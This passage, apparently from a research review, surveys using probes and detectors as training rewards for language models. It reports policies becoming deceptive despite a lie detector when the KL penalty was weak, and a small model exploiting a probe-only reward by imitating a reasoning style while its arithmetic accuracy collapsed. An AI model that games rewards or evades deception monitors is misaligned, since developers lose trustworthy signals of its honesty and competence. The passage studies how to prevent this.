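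The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of deceptive answers, a strong penalty brought the share of deceptive answers close to zero, while a weak one let it rise to around 90%. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught 91%, and almost none with DPO. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit from a penalty, but here the reference model was mostly honest, so keeping the trained model close to it also kept it honest.

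The scheme uses fewer labels than spot checks only under some conditions. In the main setting, half of the answers are deceptive, so the detector flags many answers. Cundy and Gleave estimate that the scheme needs 54,600 expensive labels, and that checking the same number of answers at random would also reward honesty over deception. In preliminary runs, a version that uses the detector's output without review needed about 48,600 fewer of these labels and gave similar results for detectors that caught 80% to 90% of deceptive answers. With more sensitive detectors, false alarms became common and deception increased again.

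A detector fitted to only 300 labelled examples could still catch 80% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 5% of truthful ones. The full detector caught about 91% and wrongly flagged 1%. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90%, a strong penalty for departing from a trusted model, and a separate monitor that doesn't influence the labels. Their detectors all learned from the same kind of data they later checked, so detectors would probably miss more deceptive answers on unfamiliar data.

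### Probes that reward corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes directly as the reward to make Gemma 3 12B state fewer falsehoods. One probe locates factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the policy can correct it, withdraw it or keep it. Two more probes score the corrections and withdrawals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. These scoring probes use attention to combine information from many tokens, so they are more flexible than a linear probe. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model.

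With the full system, false claims fell by 58% compared with the original model. This figure includes the use of the probes after training, when they chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of the 58 points:

- 10 came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
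- 13 came from the corrections and withdrawals resolving the false claims themselves.

Only the first 10 points show what training achieved when the policy answers questions without help from the probes. When the untrained model had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections, it achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained policy achieved without inserting corrections as it wrote. So a large part of the benefit comes from using probes to find mistakes, which puts much less optimisation pressure on them than using them as a reward.

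However, training against the probes did not obviously make the model's answers worse. The trained policy made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't become more accurate by making fewer claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs of answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness, and preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

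Several features of the design probably helped keep the policy from exploiting the probes. A copy of the starting model checked that each correction was readable and specific, and a correction that failed got little or no reward. The researchers capped the probes' scores, so extreme values brought no extra reward, and added a KL penalty. Training also lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that a policy might learn to exploit the probes with more optimisation.

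Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, graded the 489,260 corrections and 138,498 withdrawals used to train the scoring probes, so the probes did not learn from few labels. They did make scoring cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every response in the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. Gemini also graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

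The experiment also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of its attempts at a correction. Choosing the highest-rated attempt improved the results only slightly as the number of attempts grew. With 256 attempts, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by rating. The untrained model's activations therefore contained a much better ranking than its stated ratings did, and that ranking was still useful under fairly strong selection.

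### An accurate probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report from a Stanford course, describes a much worse result. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so the gold reward is exact. After the model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward, a linear probe could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

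Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe as the only reward. One run started from the policy that had already learned from the program's verdicts, and the other from an earlier version that had only imitated worked solutions. The table shows the average scores from the probe and the program. The program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

| Training step | Trained policy: probe | Trained policy: program | Earlier version: probe | Earlier version: program |
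|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the gold reward rose slightly and then had a long fall, the same general shape as the curves of Gao and colleagues. In the second, it was below its starting value at every later step in the table. On new problems, the accuracy of the policy's first answers dropped from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

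The probe's AUROC did not reveal this problem because it was measured on solutions that the policy wrote before the probe became its reward. In those solutions, correct arithmetic tended to go with a particular style of reasoning. The policy learned to produce the style without the correct arithmetic, and the probe's score kept rising. The style is a surface confound, like length, but nobody had identified it beforehand.

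Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the program's, which capped the score of a wrong answer at 0.1. Accuracy was then slightly higher than with the program alone, though the difference could be due to chance. This remedy requires a reliable way to check every answer, which doesn't exist for preferences. The experiment is also small, with one model and one run from each starting point, and they did not train their larger model against the probe.

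The contrast is still informative, because the same kind of probe helped with selection but ruined training. Selecting from 16 responses limits how unusual the chosen response can be, since the unmodified policy has to write it first. Training has no such limit unless a penalty imposes one. An earlier positive result also comes from selection. Cundy and Gleave report that *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reduced sycophantic responses by adding a sycophancy probe to best-of-n selection. Someone with a probe fitted to a few hundred labels can try selection at little risk before considering reinforcement learning.

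### Frozen copies, live activations and refitting

Developers who use a readout as a reward can apply it to a frozen copy of the starting model, apply it to the changing policy, or keep refitting it during training. Prasad and colleagues trained successfully with a frozen copy, but Cundy and Gleave's detector also used a frozen model, and some of their policies still became almost entirely deceptive. Freezing the model does not correct the readout's errors on unlabelled text.

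Reading the policy's own activations avoids running a second model on every response, but training can alter the activations that a readout depends on. When Prasad and colleagues applied their scoring probes to the policy's activations after training, the probes chose corrections about as well as they did with the frozen copy. This suggests that a developer can discard the frozen copy once training is over. It doesn't show that the policy's own activations would be a safe source of reward during training, because changing them had never increased the policy's reward.

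Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read a copy of the policy that they replaced with the latest version after each round, so the copy's activations lagged slightly behind the policy's. They didn't repeat the runs with a permanently frozen copy. The collapse could therefore have come entirely from text that the probe overrated, and a frozen copy might not have prevented it.

A readout can also change along with the policy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's last-layer activations into a reward model through a small attention module. After each policy update, they refit this module and the reward head and keep the rest of the reward model frozen. They refit on preference pairs made from the responses with the highest and lowest current scores for each prompt, so they need no new human labels.

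Compared with the same reinforcement learning without this addition, the method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and by 6.3 points on summarisation. After an adjustment for response length, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer responses explain only part of it.

Refitting the reward model can help it keep up with the policy's changing activations, but it adds no information about what people want. If the reward model overrates flattering responses, those responses will often score highest, and refitting will then strengthen this bias. To correct this kind of error, someone has to label the policy's new responses.

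Gao and colleagues estimate how much new labels could help. If training runs in k rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula for reinforcement learning gains the term βd log k. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, three rounds instead of one would add 1.1 to the gold reward. This assumes that the reward model is equally good in every round, but splitting 300 labels into three sets of 100 would make each reward model much worse.

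A probe on a frozen copy partly avoids this problem. The activations for the old responses stay the same, so each refit can use all the labels collected so far. One could fit the first probe to 200 labels, optimise the policy gently, and use the remaining 100 labels on pairs of responses from the new policy. Those labels would show whether the probe still agrees with people on the new policy's responses, and could then be used to refit it. Asghari and colleagues found that collecting labels on the current policy's responses helped considerably, though they used thousands of labels and a simulated rater.

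None of these studies varies the number of labels, the type of readout and the amount of optimisation together. Aouad and colleagues vary the number of labels and the amount of optimisation, but only for fully fine-tuned reward models. Yang and colleagues test several kinds of fine-tuned reward model under best-of-n selection and PPO, with 20,000 pairs. Cundy and Gleave vary the detector's accuracy mainly by moving its threshold, not by changing the number of labels used to train it. The successes and failures of probes as rewards come from different models, tasks and penalties, so comparing them can't show whether a probe fitted to 300 labels is easier or harder to exploit than a reward model fine-tuned on the same 300.

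The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Aouad and colleagues already have about a million responses with gold rewards, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. Researchers could run these responses through a frozen model once, fit probes to 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons from varied prompts, and plot the gold reward of the responses each probe selects against the number of comparisons. They could then plot the same curve for reward models fine-tuned on the same comparisons, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.
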